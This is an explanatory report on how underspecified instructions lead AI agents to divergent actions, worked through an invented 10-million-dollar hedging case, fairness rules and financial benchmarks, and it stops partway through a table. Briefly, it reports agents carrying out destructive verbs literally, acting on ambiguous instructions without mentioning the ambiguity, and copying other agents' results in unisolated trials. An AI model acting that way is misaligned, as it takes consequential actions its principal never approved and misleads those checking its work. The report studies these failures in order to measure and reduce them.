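# Underspecified instructions to AI agents and the divergent actions they produce

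## What makes an instruction underspecified

An instruction is underspecified when its wording and the context available to the recipient do not determine which action the person giving it wants. People often give each other such instructions, such as "book somewhere nice for Friday", and rely on shared habits to interpret them, asking a quick question when those habits aren't enough. AI agents receive them too. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by placing orders, sending payments or changing files. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

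In an invented example, an agent manages a share portfolio worth 10 million dollars, and its principal tells it to "hedge if needed". Hedging means taking a second position that tends to gain when the first one loses, which reduces the owner's losses if the portfolio falls. Although a colleague on a trading desk would find nothing odd in this instruction, it leaves open when a hedge is needed, how large it should be and what the agent may trade to build it.

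Each point that an instruction leaves open is a gap. A reading is one way of filling all the gaps, and it leads to one course of action. An agent told to "hedge if needed" might wait for a sharp fall and then buy put options, which gain value when prices drop. It might instead sell index futures one morning because the central bank announces interest rates that afternoon, or do nothing for a year because it sees no need. All three readings are defensible, but they leave the principal with very different portfolios.

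### From a sentence to an order

A language model by itself only turns text into text. Whatever lets it act belongs to the harness, the software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tools and can block or pause its actions. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) and *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) both divide the work in roughly this way. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, lists four parts that a harness must have: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and sees the result; a set of tools; some management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. (The same word also names the test suites that researchers use to grade models, which is a different thing.)

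The loop itself is simple. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes it for programmers. In the portfolio case it would run like this:

1. The harness sends the model the principal's message along with a list of tools. For each tool the list gives a name, a description and the arguments that the tool accepts.
2. The model replies with a structured request, for instance the name of an order tool plus an instrument, a direction and a quantity.
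3. The harness runs the code behind that tool, which sends the order to the broker.
4. The harness adds the result, such as the price at which the order went through, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without asking for a tool.

The model doesn't contact the broker directly, but it writes the request in step 2, and that request must be specific. An order tool's quantity field accepts only a number, so the model can't enter "as needed". It can ask the principal or not call the tool, but if it calls the tool without asking, it must supply a figure that the principal never gave. The resulting order looks exact, and nothing in it marks which values came from the principal and which the model made up.

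A model's default is the reading it usually adopts when an instruction leaves a gap. Defaults also depend on the harness, which determines what the model sees before it writes anything. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, each in one complete version and six versions with some information blurred or missing. Moving DeepSeek V4 Pro from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised its average success on the incomplete versions by 8.6 percentage points, while the same move lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1 points. A statement about how a model handles vague instructions therefore means little unless it names the harness.

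### The same words, complete and incomplete

Suppose the portfolio's owner has a written policy on when to hedge, how much and with which instruments. An agent whose context includes the policy can treat "hedge if needed" as a complete instruction to apply it. The same three words are underspecified for an agent that doesn't have the policy.

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, build their definition on this dependence. They call a request underspecified when the request and the available context together do not determine the intended sequence of actions. They distinguish this from ambiguity, which they treat as a property of language, since a word can have several dictionary meanings but only one in a given situation. Huang and colleagues instead count ambiguity and missing information as two forms of underspecification.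 In the complete version of one of their tasks, the agent is asked for a line count of a file. In the ambiguous version it is asked for a suitable summary, and in the version with missing information it is given the file's name but not told what to produce. The two usages are compatible if ambiguity counts as underspecification only when the context fails to resolve it, and the rest of this report uses the term in that sense.

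Huang and colleagues note that the information an agent needs can be in the request, in standing guidance, in a tool's description or in what a tool returns. This makes some cases borderline. If the hedging policy is in a folder the agent can open, the instruction is incomplete when it arrives and becomes complete only if the agent reads the file.

An instruction that was complete when given can also become underspecified while the agent works, because the agent can lose context. A model can take in only so much text at once, and long tasks fill that space. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, its harness for programming work, describes "compaction", in which the harness automatically summarises the conversation when the limit approaches. Project instructions in a dedicated file survive the summary, but instructions given only in conversation may not. If a principal types "no futures, please"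 on Monday, the agent may no longer have that sentence by Thursday. This is one practical reason to put the important terms in a task contract, a written and checkable statement of what the agent should do and may do.

### Three problems that look the same from outside

An unwelcome action by an agent does not prove that the instruction was at fault. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, offer a piece of notation that helps to sort the cases. Let *H* be the set of all solutions that satisfy the stated requirements, and let *H*\* be the set of solutions that the person who set the task would accept. The task is ambiguous, in their terms, if *H* contains everything in *H*\* and something more:

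*H* ⊋ *H*\*

Put plainly, some actions fit the words and would still be unwelcome. Selling futures this morning may be one of them.

When an agent carries out a clear instruction badly, its action lies outside *H*. She and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to request 30 dollars from someone. The agent picks the tool that sends money, which no reading of "request" covers. The agent may also pick the right tool but enter the wrong amount. They contrast both errors with an instruction to "handle" a payment request, which might mean paying it, rejecting it or reporting back. An agent that simply pays has chosen among these readings without grounds.

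Agents often fail through bad execution even when their instructions are complete, so a raw failure rate overstates the effect of missing information. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, runs with complete instructions succeeded only 76.5% of the time on average, counting runs that exceeded the 300-second limit as failures. When the researchers left out the goal of the same tasks, success fell to 12.5%. The 64-point drop is a much better measure of the missing goal's effect than the 87.5% failure rate, but it still overstates how often agents guessed wrong, because an agent that stopped to ask got no reply and could not finish.

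**A clear instruction with the wrong target.** Suppose the principal confuses two companies with similar names and orders the agent to sell every share of the wrong one before noon. The instruction has no relevant gap, and the agent carries it out faithfully. In the notation above, *H* and *H*\* do not overlap. Kobalczyk and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every acceptable solution meets the stated requirements. The case matters in practice because it needs a different remedy. More detail would narrow *H* around the wrong target without bringing it closer to the right one. A stated purpose ("we want out of airlines") would help more, since the agent could then notice that the named company makes furniture.

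A model normally produces text by drawing each next piece from a range of likely continuations, so two runs on identical input can end differently. Spread is how much actions, or their results, differ between runs or models given the same instruction and the same situation. Kobalczyk and colleagues warn against treating a wide spread as proof of a vague instruction, because a model's outputs can also vary when the problem is too hard for it or when it makes things up, even if the problem statement is perfectly clear.

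It is easy to miss that an instruction is underspecified when an agent responds to it the same way every time. An agent with a strong default may answer "hedge if needed" with the same put options in twenty runs in a row. The runs barely differ, but the instruction is still underspecified, because the principal never said that put options were acceptable. Agreement between runs is evidence about the agent's habits, so finding out what the principal wanted requires other evidence.

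### When a task is well-posed

Mathematicians have a word for problems that are fit to solve. Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea of a well-posed problem in 1902, for equations that describe physical processes. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Well-posed problem* states it for any problem that takes some initial data *u* and asks for a solution *z*. There are three conditions:

- a solution exists for every admissible *u*;
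- the solution is unique;
- the solution is stable: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that two sets of data closer together than δ have solutions closer together than ε.

Bellenot (2014), in *The well posed student*, gives the reasons in everyday terms. The physical world will do something, so a solution should exist, and it usually does the same thing in similar conditions. Since measurements of the starting conditions contain noise, a little noise should not radically change the answer. His example of failure is the attempt to work out yesterday's temperatures from today's. The function

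*u*(*x*, *t*) = ε sin(*nx*) exp(−*n*²*t*)

solves the heat equation and is never larger than ε at time *t* = 0. One unit of time earlier it reaches ε exp(*n*²), which for *n* = 3 is already about 8,100 times ε. Two records that agree almost perfectly today can thus belong to wildly different pasts.

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, apply the idea to questions put to language models. They call a question ill-posed if it has no valid answer or several plausible ones. Each of Hadamard's conditions needs some adjustment for agents' tasks, and uniqueness needs the most.

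The existence condition carries over almost unchanged. At least one action available to the agent must satisfy the instruction. If a principal asks an agent to hedge a portfolio but forbids it to open any new position, the agent cannot comply. The principal has specified too much rather than too little, and a more skilled agent could not fix the problem.

If an instruction had to permit exactly one action, every instruction would be underspecified. Even "buy 1,000 shares of this company today" does not fix the minute, the exchange or whether to split the order. Within limits, a sensible principal does not care about these details and should not have to. For tasks, an instruction therefore settles the action in a weaker sense if every action that satisfies it is acceptable to the principal. In the notation of Kobalczyk and colleagues, *H* may contain many actions as long as all of them lie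 in *H*\*.

The weaker condition is harder to check than uniqueness, which one can verify on paper. Acceptability depends on the principal, who may not have considered futures before the agent sells some. A principal can therefore believe in good faith that a task is well-posed and be wrong.

Finally, stability should mean that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning doesn't change the action. A small change in market data can still change the action, because many good instructions contain a deliberate threshold. For example, "hedge once the portfolio has fallen 10%" (again an illustrative figure) produces no trade at 9.9% and a large one at 10%. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 0.913 on a task under one wording and 0.551 under a neutral rewording, with all other settings the same. The size of that gap shouldn't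 be assumed to hold for the large models that would manage money, but it shows that instability can come from the model as well as from the instruction, since both wordings asked for the same thing.

A task is well posed when at least one available action satisfies it, the principal would accept every action that satisfies it, and rewording the task does not change the answer. "Hedge if needed" fails the second condition unless the context supplies a policy or the principal would accept anything that counts as a hedge.

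### Why acting makes it worse

Anyone who has asked a chatbot a vague question has seen this problem. The chatbot picks one interpretation and writes three paragraphs, and the user sees that it misunderstood and asks again, losing only a minute. She and colleagues distinguish chatbots, which produce text for a person to review, from agents, which can take actions that are consequential and hard to undo.

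In the portfolio case, a chatbot asked about hedging might recommend selling index futures, and the owner could say no, but an agent with an order tool would sell them itself. The owner would then learn of the misunderstanding only after the trade, when it is too late to correct it beforehand, and would have to make a second trade at the current market price to get out.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases in which the verb in the instruction, such as "finalize", had several practical meanings. In all five, the models acted without mentioning the ambiguity. The paper also includes cases in which a model took a destructive verb literally and carried it out. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that the behaviour occurs but are little evidence of how often.

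A harness can restore some of the gap between proposing an action and taking it. Claude Code, for instance, lets users write rules that allow a tool call, deny it, or make the agent ask first. But these rules match the tool's name and the pattern of its arguments, so a rule that holds every futures order until a person approves it cannot identify which orders result from a misread instruction.

After the first order goes through, the harness adds the new position to the model's context for all later steps. The agent may then adjust the position, extend it when it expires or raise cash to support it. Each step is reasonable given the position, but the agent took that position based on a guess about what "needed" meant.

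## Finding what an instruction leaves open

Gaps are easiest to find before the agent receives the instruction. The writer is likely to miss them, because someone who knows which situations call for a hedge will read that knowledge into the word "needed". If the agent has to complete a form, such as an order, it helps for the writer to try filling in the required fields using only the instruction. The agent would have to guess at any field that the writer can't complete without knowledge that isn't in the instruction.

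The procedure has five steps:

1. List the tools the agent may use and the arguments each one requires. Try to fill them in using only the instruction and the documents the agent will have.
2. Write down every argument that stays empty or that could take more than one value. Then go through the kinds of gap in the table below, since some gaps, such as an unstated prohibition, correspond to no field on any form.
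3. For each gap, write two readings that a competent stranger could defend. A colleague who has not discussed the task will be better at this than the writer.
4. Work out in numbers what each reading would lead to in at least two different situations.
5. Cross out every gap whose readings would all be acceptable to the principal. What remains is the list of open points.

The last step keeps the list short. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar filter for questions about investments. It treats an open point as material only if changing it moves the answer by more than the reporting tolerance.

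### The kinds of gap

Huang and colleagues sort missing or ambiguous information into goal, context and constraint. The classification here adds trigger and amount, which are needed for instructions that move money. The examples come from the invented portfolio.

| Kind | What it should settle | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The end state that counts as done | "Protect the portfolio" (from a crash, or from monthly swings?) | "Look at the airline shares" |
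| Context | The assets, accounts and data that the task concerns | "Sell the Alphabet shares" (the company has two listed share classes) | "Use the limits from the last review", when the agent has no copy |
| Constraint | What the agent may not do, or may do only with approval | "Avoid risky instruments" (does that rule out buying a put option?) | No word on whether the agent may borrow |
| Trigger | When to act | "If the market drops sharply" (in a day or in a quarter?) | "Buy protection", with no date or condition |
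| Amount | How much to trade or spend | "Put 100,000 dollars into the two funds" (each, or together?) | "Trim the bank shares" |

One could fit the trigger and the amount into the original three kinds. They hardly matter in many office tasks, because the request is the signal to start and the file determines how much work there is. They matter more in a standing instruction about money, which may not be triggered for months and whose amount directly scales the gain or loss. Other fields use different categories. For software operations, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varies how clear the intent is, how firmly the instruction fixes its target and how far the action could reach.

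A careful reader can find an ambiguity by going through an instruction word by word. That won't reveal a missing constraint, because no word in the instruction corresponds to it, so the procedure also works from the tools and the table. One phrase can have both problems. In "hedge if needed", the trigger is ambiguous and the amount is missing.

### "Act fairly" with 200 to divide

Some goals sound like instructions but only name a family of rules. Suppose an agent pays the debts of someone who has died. Three creditors have valid claims of 100, 200 and 300, and the estate contains only 200. The executor tells the agent to "act fairly". Four well-known rules give four different sets of payments:

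| Rule | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional division | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Equal awards | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Talmudic rule | 50 | 75 | 75 |

Proportional division pays every creditor the same fraction of their claim, here 200/600, or one third. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, describe it as a frequent solution in modern law, based on the view that each dollar of debt deserves the same treatment. They don't think it is the only reasonable system. For instance, if the estate is smaller than the smallest debt, one can argue that the creditors should share equally, because nobody can get more than the whole estate and so any part of a claim above that amount is irrelevant.

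The equal awards rule extends that idea to larger estates. *The Three Musketeers. Old Solutions to Bankruptcy Problems* (Herrero, 2000) defines it as an equal division in which nobody receives more than her claim. The cap has no effect here because each share, 66.7, is below the smallest claim. Aumann and Maschler report that most major codifiers of Jewish law adopted the rule, including Maimonides in the twelfth century.

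The equal-losses rule divides the shortfall equally instead. The claims add up to 600, so the creditors must lose 400 between them. An equal share of 133.3 would leave the smallest creditor owing 33.3, which the rule forbids. She gets nothing and loses 100, and the other two split the remaining loss, at 150 each. Maimonides divided awards equally when there was money to distribute, but he also defended dividing losses equally in another situation. If every bidder at an auction backs out and the seller can't sell the object to anyone else, the bidders share the seller's loss equally, though none pays more than he bid.

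The Mishna, the legal text on which the Talmud builds, gives the payments of 50, 75 and 75 without stating a general rule. The payments puzzled commentators for about two thousand years, and one modern scholar suspected copying errors. *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (O'Neill, 1980), a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1982, prompted Aumann and Maschler to look for the rule.

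They found it in another passage. Two people hold a garment; one claims all of it and the other claims half. The Mishna awards them three quarters and one quarter. Whoever claims half concedes the other half, so only half is in dispute, and the two split that part equally. (Proportional division would give two thirds and one third.)

Each pair of creditors can apply the same test to what they receive together. The creditors with claims of 100 and 200 receive 125 between them. The smaller creditor can claim only 100 of this and so concedes 25. They split the disputed 100 equally, so the smaller creditor gets 50 and the larger gets 75. The creditors with claims of 200 and 300 receive 150 between them. Each claims all of it, so each gets 75. Aumann and Maschler prove that for any estate and any set of debts, exactly one division passes this test for every pair. They also show that this division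 coincides with the nucleolus, a standard solution for games in which players can form coalitions.

So a creditor with a claim of 300 may receive anything from 66.7 to 150, and an agent that pays either sum could reasonably argue that it acted fairly. *The Three Musketeers* (Villar and Herrero, 2000) compares these four rules to clarify which kinds of situation suit each one. For an executor, it is more useful to ask which rule suits the situation than which is fair in general. In a real insolvency, the law usually fixes the order of payment, so an agent that had the law in its context and was told to follow it would have much less to decide.

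Adding a worked example to the instruction may not show which rule is intended. If the estate contains 300 instead of 200, the Talmudic rule pays 50, 100 and 150, as proportional division does. If it contains 100, the Talmudic rule pays everyone 33.3, as equal awards does. An executor who saw an agent pay 50, 100 and 150 would not know which rule it had followed until it divided a smaller estate.

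The same conflict arises in lending. Researchers use both equal approval rates and equal treatment of creditworthy applicants as definitions of fairness, and the instruction "lend fairly" doesn't specify which to apply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 50 of 100 in another. A lender who somehow approved exactly the people who would repay would treat all creditworthy applicants alike, but would approve 80% of one group and 50% of the other. To equalise the approval rates, the lender would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not.

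### "Hedge if needed" on 10 million dollars

With a hedge, the differences depend on how the market moves next. In this example, the portfolio moves one for one with the market. The figures that follow are illustrative and leave out dividends, interest and trading costs other than the price of the options.

An agent told to "hedge if needed" might do nothing. It might short index futures, a position that gains what the index loses, to cover half the portfolio or all of it. It might spend $200,000 on put options struck 5% below the market, which give the right to sell at 95% of today's level. Or it might sell half the shares and hold the cash. The table gives the gain or loss in dollars when the options expire.

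| Reading | Market falls 10% | Market unchanged | Market rises 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −1,000,000 | 0 | +1,000,000 |
| Short futures on half | −500,000 | 0 | +500,000 |
| Short futures on all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy puts for 200,000 | −700,000 | −200,000 | +800,000 |
| Sell half the shares | −500,000 | 0 | +500,000 |

The put options need a word of explanation. If *r* is the market's return, written as a fraction, then the portfolio with puts gains or loses

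10,000,000 × max(*r*, −0.05) − 200,000

dollars. The owner bears the first 5% of any fall, which costs up to 500,000 dollars, and has spent 200,000 on the options whatever happens. The loss therefore never exceeds 700,000, even in a crash. In a mild decline, though, this is the most expensive of the five readings. After a fall of exactly 5%, the owner with puts has lost 700,000 and the owner who did nothing has lost 500,000. The puts do better than doing nothing only once the fall exceeds 7%, and better than futures on half only once it exceeds 14%. A principal can't rank the readings without saying which kind of fall matters, and that is a gap in the goal.

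The trigger can matter as much as the instrument. Suppose the agent waits until the market has fallen 10%, then shorts futures on half of the remaining 9 million dollars, and the market climbs back to where it started. The shares recover the 1 million dollars they had lost, but the futures lose 500,000 dollars, so the portfolio ends 500,000 dollars down. An agent that had shorted futures on half the portfolio at the outset would have broken even.

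Two rows of the table are identical because, in this simple model, shorting futures on half the portfolio produces the same result as selling half the shares, whatever the market does. Outside the model, a sale may create a tax bill, and it gives up the shares' voting rights. Futures leave the shares in place but require collateral, and the owner may have to find cash quickly if the market rises. A principal who cares only about the portfolio's value could accept either action, but one who has promised a family member never to sell would have to rule out the sale.

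The spread of actions therefore can't be inferred from the spread of results, or the reverse. The five readings lead to five different actions in every column. After a 10% fall, these actions produce four different results, up to 1,000,000 dollars apart. In an unchanged market they produce only two, and four of the five readings give the same result. Someone who compared agents by their profits over a quiet month would conclude that they understood the instruction in nearly the same way. Agents that take the same action can also get different results, since two agents that buy the same options on different days may pay very different prices.

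### A broker's advice on prompts

The instruction in the example is invented, but brokers see ones like it. *Specificity Guide*, which the broker Public published in April 2026 for customers who give trading instructions to its agents, pairs weak prompts with strong ones. One weak prompt is "Hedge my portfolio". In the strong version, the customer tells the agent to buy put options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, if the VIX exceeds 25. (The VIX measures how much movement in US shares option prices imply.) The customer also sets the expiry at 45 days, limits the budget to 1% of the portfolio, and chooses the strike by the option's delta, the amount its price moves when the fund moves one dollar.

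The strong prompt fills three gaps in the weak one by specifying a trigger, an instrument and an amount. Public rewrites "Sell my stocks if the market crashes" in the same way. The new version defines a crash as a fall of more than 7% from the fund's highest price in 52 weeks, and it specifies selling half of all share positions over two trading days.

The strong hedging prompt still has a large gap. It doesn't specify whether the agent should buy once or on every trading day that the VIX stays above 25. With the 10 million dollar portfolio, one purchase costs up to 100,000 dollars. If the VIX stays above 25 for three weeks and the 1% budget applies to each purchase rather than the total, fifteen purchases could cost about 1.5 million dollars. The prompt also doesn't specify when to close the position. A template later in the same guide adds a rule to remove the hedge when the VIX drops below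 18.

Another strong prompt tells the agent to rebalance a portfolio monthly, with 25% of the money in a bond fund, but only if some holding "drifts more than 5% from target". The quoted phrase has two natural readings. If 5% means percentage points, the bond fund's upper limit is 30% of the portfolio. If it means 5% of the target, which is 1.25 points, the limit is 26.25%. On a portfolio of 10 million dollars, the two limits are 375,000 dollars apart.

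The guide's test is "If ten traders could interpret your prompt ten different ways, it's too vague." This works well as a warning sign, because disagreement among readers reveals a gap, but agreement is much weaker evidence that a prompt is complete. In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) showed five annotators financial questions that each had two defensible answers, along with the relevant passage from a company's filing. The annotators agreed unanimously on 93% of the questions, but about two thirds of their answers used a different reading from the one the questioner was supposed to have in mind. They reported noticing a second defensible answer in fewer than 8% of cases. Ten traders might likewise agree on a reading that the prompt's author didn't intend.

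### Questions that look complete

The question "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" names a company and a standard accounting measure, but Meta's filing for 2023 supports two answers. Operating income was 46.75 billion dollars for the whole company and 62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment, which runs its social networks. The company-wide figure is lower because Meta's other segment made a loss. An agent that used the segment figure to value the whole company would start from a number about a third too high.

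In September 2026, Wang and colleagues released FinInteract, a benchmark of 173 questions of this kind (53 in English and 120 in Chinese) about 61 companies. FinInteract defines five kinds of ambiguity. The part of the company is ambiguous in 94 questions, the definition of the measure in 63, the accounting policy in nine, the period in seven and the version of the filing in none.

Each question has a default reading, an intended reading and a hidden note that identifies the intended one without giving the answer. Before replying, the agent can search the filing and put yes-or-no questions to a simulated user, who answers from the note. The researchers tested sixteen models. When the models could ask questions, the best of those that took the full set, Qwen3.5-35B, gave the intended answer 28.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 44.0% in a smaller pilot across several vendors. When the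 researchers gave the note to five of the models, accuracy rose to between 90.2% and 95.4%, so these models could usually find the right number in a filing once they were told which one to look for.

The low scores need careful interpretation. While building the set, the researchers discarded any question for which two or more of ten blind attempts found both the intended reading and its answer, so the set is deliberately hard to guess. People who attempted 50 of the questions under the same rules scored only 30%. Eleven of the sixteen models did no better when they could ask questions and search than when they could only search. Some of the labels are also open to doubt. For Meta, the benchmark treats the segment's figure as the default reading, although most people who ask for a company's operating income surely mean the figure for the whole company.

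A comparison within the same data is more robust. When GPT-4o could search but not ask, 12.1% of its answers matched the intended reading and 37.0% matched the default. On an ordinary test with one official answer per question, the model would have scored about three times as high if the test's author had assumed the default reading. A principal who checks an agent's work against a single expected figure can be misled in the same way.

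In the Meta question a reader can at least point to the word that causes the trouble. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RealFin*, published in February 2026, studied questions in which a necessary premise is simply absent. They collected 1,178 exam-style questions in English and Chinese and wrote 842 variants that lacked something. They removed four kinds of premise:

- a background assumption, such as the course of interest rates;
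- the method that links the inputs to the answer, such as a valuation model or a depreciation rule;
- a boundary, such as a condition in a loan contract;
- the governing standard, such as international or US accounting rules.

This is a good checklist for the context row of the table above. The instruction "Value our stake in the supplier" can produce very different values under two standard valuation models, even though it reads as a complete request.

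RealFin's headline scores are harder to use. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to fifteen models, most of them old by now, and general-purpose models often scored higher on the incomplete English questions than on the complete ones. GPT-5.1-mini went from 80.6% to 89.0%. Dai and colleagues suggest that a model's guessed assumption sometimes happened to match the answer key. But if a question has no justified answer, matching the key doesn't show that the model noticed the missing premise. The pairs also differ in more than the missing premise, since the incomplete version of the researchers' bond example contains facts that the original did not. RealFin reports that the general-purpose models did worse on the incomplete questions in Chinese, but only two of the five did. GPT-5.1-mini lost about 12 points and DeepSeek-V3 lost one, while the other three gained 11 or more.

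A further test replaced the keyed answer with "none of the above" and, for eight models, also checked whether the explanation identified the missing premise. GPT-OSS-120B chose the right option for 89.1% of the English questions but identified what was missing in only 20.7%. Fin-R1-7B, a small model trained for finance, had the highest rate of identifying the missing premise, at 42.5%. A model's bare statement that a question lacks information is therefore weak evidence that it has found the gap. Someone who uses a model to check a draft instruction should have it name the missing item and give two ways to supply it.

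### When the gap is in the data

Even a precise instruction can go wrong because of what the agent reads afterwards. In a study that appeared in October 2026, Yadav and colleagues worked with Indian mutual funds, for which they could compute the correct answer under every reading. They give five correct answers to the question "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?", ranging from 13.66% to 15.67% a year. Two of these cover the same three years and underlying shares, but the fund returned 14.72% a year to people who bought it directly and 13.97% to people who bought through a distributor, whose commission comes out of the fund's fees. They list fourteen points that a financial question can leave open, from the choice of comparison index to the tax rule in force on the day of sale.

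The researchers ran three studies, each with a different source of trouble. In one, a lookup tool returned a single record with an ambiguous field name, and its figure was not the quantity the question asked for. Three somewhat older models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B, answered wrongly in 96 of 126 cases. When the tool returned all the candidate figures with clear labels, the models were wrong in 7 of 126. In one case with the ambiguous field, GPT-4.1 was asked for the month's net inflow into a category of funds and reported 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is ten million) from a field called "growth". That number was the change in the funds' total assets, which includes market gains. The actual inflow was 29,329 crore. The researchers repeated the test with five more models. Four were wrong in 99 to 113 of 126 cases, while the recent GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 38 and mostly flagged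 the problem or asked for clarification.

Another study gave eleven current models a table with every alternative labelled. Most set out the alternatives, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in every answer the researchers could score reliably. The table's layout still affected the order, as 130 of the 145 answers that showed both ways of buying a fund began with whichever was in the first column.

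The remaining study concerned facts about the investor. India withholds tax when a non-resident sells a debt fund, so the payment depends on the seller's residency. After the researchers removed the residency field from the investor's profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro quoted the figure for a resident in 20 of 20 runs and never mentioned the assumption. The investor was a non-resident, so that figure was 16,484 rupees too high on a payment of about 536,000. When the profile included residency, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the facts they needed unprompted and got all 20 of their runs right, across this case and a second one about capital gains. Because Yadav and colleagues chose Gemini 3.1 Pro for its failures in earlier trials, they present their work as evidence of how such errors arise and do not estimate how often they occur.

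When the questions from the lookup study were rewritten to name exactly the quantity needed, the number of wrong answers fell only from 131 to 130 out of 558. More precise questions did not make up for unclear field names, so the first step of the procedure has to include the data that the agent's tools return. If a principal writes "hedge once the index has fallen 10%", someone should check whether the "change" field in the agent's price feed is measured from yesterday's close or from the start of the year.

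## Measuring the spread by repeated runs

Listing the gaps in an instruction doesn't show which of them matter for a particular agent. The agent may fill one gap the same way every time and another differently on each run. To find out, a tester gives the agent the same instruction in the same situation many times and compares its actions. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) points out, for agents that work with medical records, that a single run shows whether the agent was right but not whether it is consistent.

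### The test, step by step

1. Freeze the situation. Save a copy of everything the agent will see, including the instruction, the documents, the account balances, the prices and the date. Keep the model, the harness and their settings the same.
2. Run the agent many times in a simulator, where its orders change only a copy of the account. Start every run from a fresh copy.
3. Group the actions that the principal would regard as equivalent.
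4. Compute the spread.
5. Fix one gap in the instruction, leave the others open and run the test again. Then undo that change and fix the next gap.

The tools' outputs have to be held fixed along with the rest of the situation. With a live price feed, the agent might get different prices on the second run, and the tester couldn't tell whether it acted differently because it read the instruction differently or because the prices had changed. For *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) built ten simulated tools for e-mail, calendars and similar office work that always return the same output for the same input. Any difference between runs then comes from the model. Real tools vary too, so such a test probably understates the spread a principal would see in use.

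The runs must also be independent. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) isolated each agent in its own computing environment because, in trial runs without this isolation, some agents found and copied other agents' results.

A tester can also rerun an agent from a point partway through a task. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) replayed coding agents from identical points in three tasks. The next action varied between replays at five of the ten points tested. There were only four to six replays per point, so more replays may have shown variation at some of the other five. *GraphACM* (2026) uses complete runs. It merges equivalent states from different runs and compares the actions the agent took from each. Both methods help a tester find where the runs diverged when their final positions differ.

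Deciding which actions to group together takes the most judgement. One order for 1,000 shares and two orders for 500 leave the same position, and counting them as different would inflate the spread. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), which studies programs that play video games, groups actions mechanically by copying a game state, trying each of the 15 possible actions from it, and merging those with identical consequences before computing the spread. A trading simulator allows the same check. But actions with identical consequences in the simulator may still be different to the principal. An owner who has promised never to sell, for instance, needs sales and futures in separate groups even where they earn the same money. It is best to settle the groups before looking at the results.

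The agent's final message is a poor basis for grouping runs. Yagubyan found that fewer than 5% of final messages matched word for word, even when the runs made the same tool calls.

Some runs end without a decision. *ARIA* (2026), which uses agents to test car display software, ran six test scenarios five times each. For each scenario, all the runs that reached a verdict reached the same one. Most of the variation came from runs that crashed or hit a step limit. Runs that crash and runs that stop to ask the principal a question should therefore each have their own category, separate from runs in which the agent looks at the market and decides not to hedge.

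### Putting a number on it

Suppose an agent is told to "hedge if needed" on the 10 million dollar portfolio in ten separate runs. In five runs it buys put options for 200,000 dollars, in three it shorts index futures on half the portfolio, and in two it does nothing. The proportions of runs are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The usual measure for a split of this kind is entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the share of runs that took action *i*, then

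*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.49 bits.

Entropy is zero when every run takes the same action and highest when the runs divide evenly among the actions. Raising 2 to the power *H* gives a more intuitive figure. Here 2^1.49 is about 2.8, so the runs are as spread out as if they were divided evenly among 2.8 actions.

A simpler measure is the probability that two runs differ:

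1 − Σ *p*ᵢ² = 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62.

This formula treats the observed shares as the agent's true probabilities. Of the 45 pairs of different runs among the ten, 31 differ in their actions, a share of 0.69. That share is the better estimate of the chance that two new runs will differ, because the formula also pairs each run with itself.

Neither measure takes account of how far apart the actions are. Five runs that do nothing and five that sell everything have an entropy of one bit, and so do two groups of five that buy slightly different numbers of options. For amounts it is better to use dollars. After a 10% fall in the market, the ten runs above would have lost 700,000 dollars five times, 500,000 three times and 1,000,000 twice. The range, from the worst result to the best, is 500,000 dollars. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the results, is 200,000 dollars.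 (It runs from the median of the lower five results to the median of the upper five. Some software uses a slightly different rule.)

It is useful to report both the range and the interquartile range. Suppose one of the three runs with futures gets the units wrong and shorts 50 million dollars' worth instead of 5 million. After the same fall, that run gains 4 million dollars, and after a 10% rise it would have lost as much. The range grows from 500,000 to 5 million dollars. The interquartile range stays at 200,000 because it excludes the extremes, which a principal with real money should worry about most.

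The result also depends on what the tester counts as an action. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) computes entropy over whole sequences of steps and, separately, over the tools used. If an agent always buys the same puts but only sometimes reads the news first, its sequences vary but its final position, which matters more to most principals, does not.

In the fifth step the tester changes the instruction and compares. The next table continues the invented case.

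| Instruction | Split of ten runs | Entropy (bits) | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hedge if needed" | 5 puts, 3 futures, 2 nothing | 1.49 | 0.62 |
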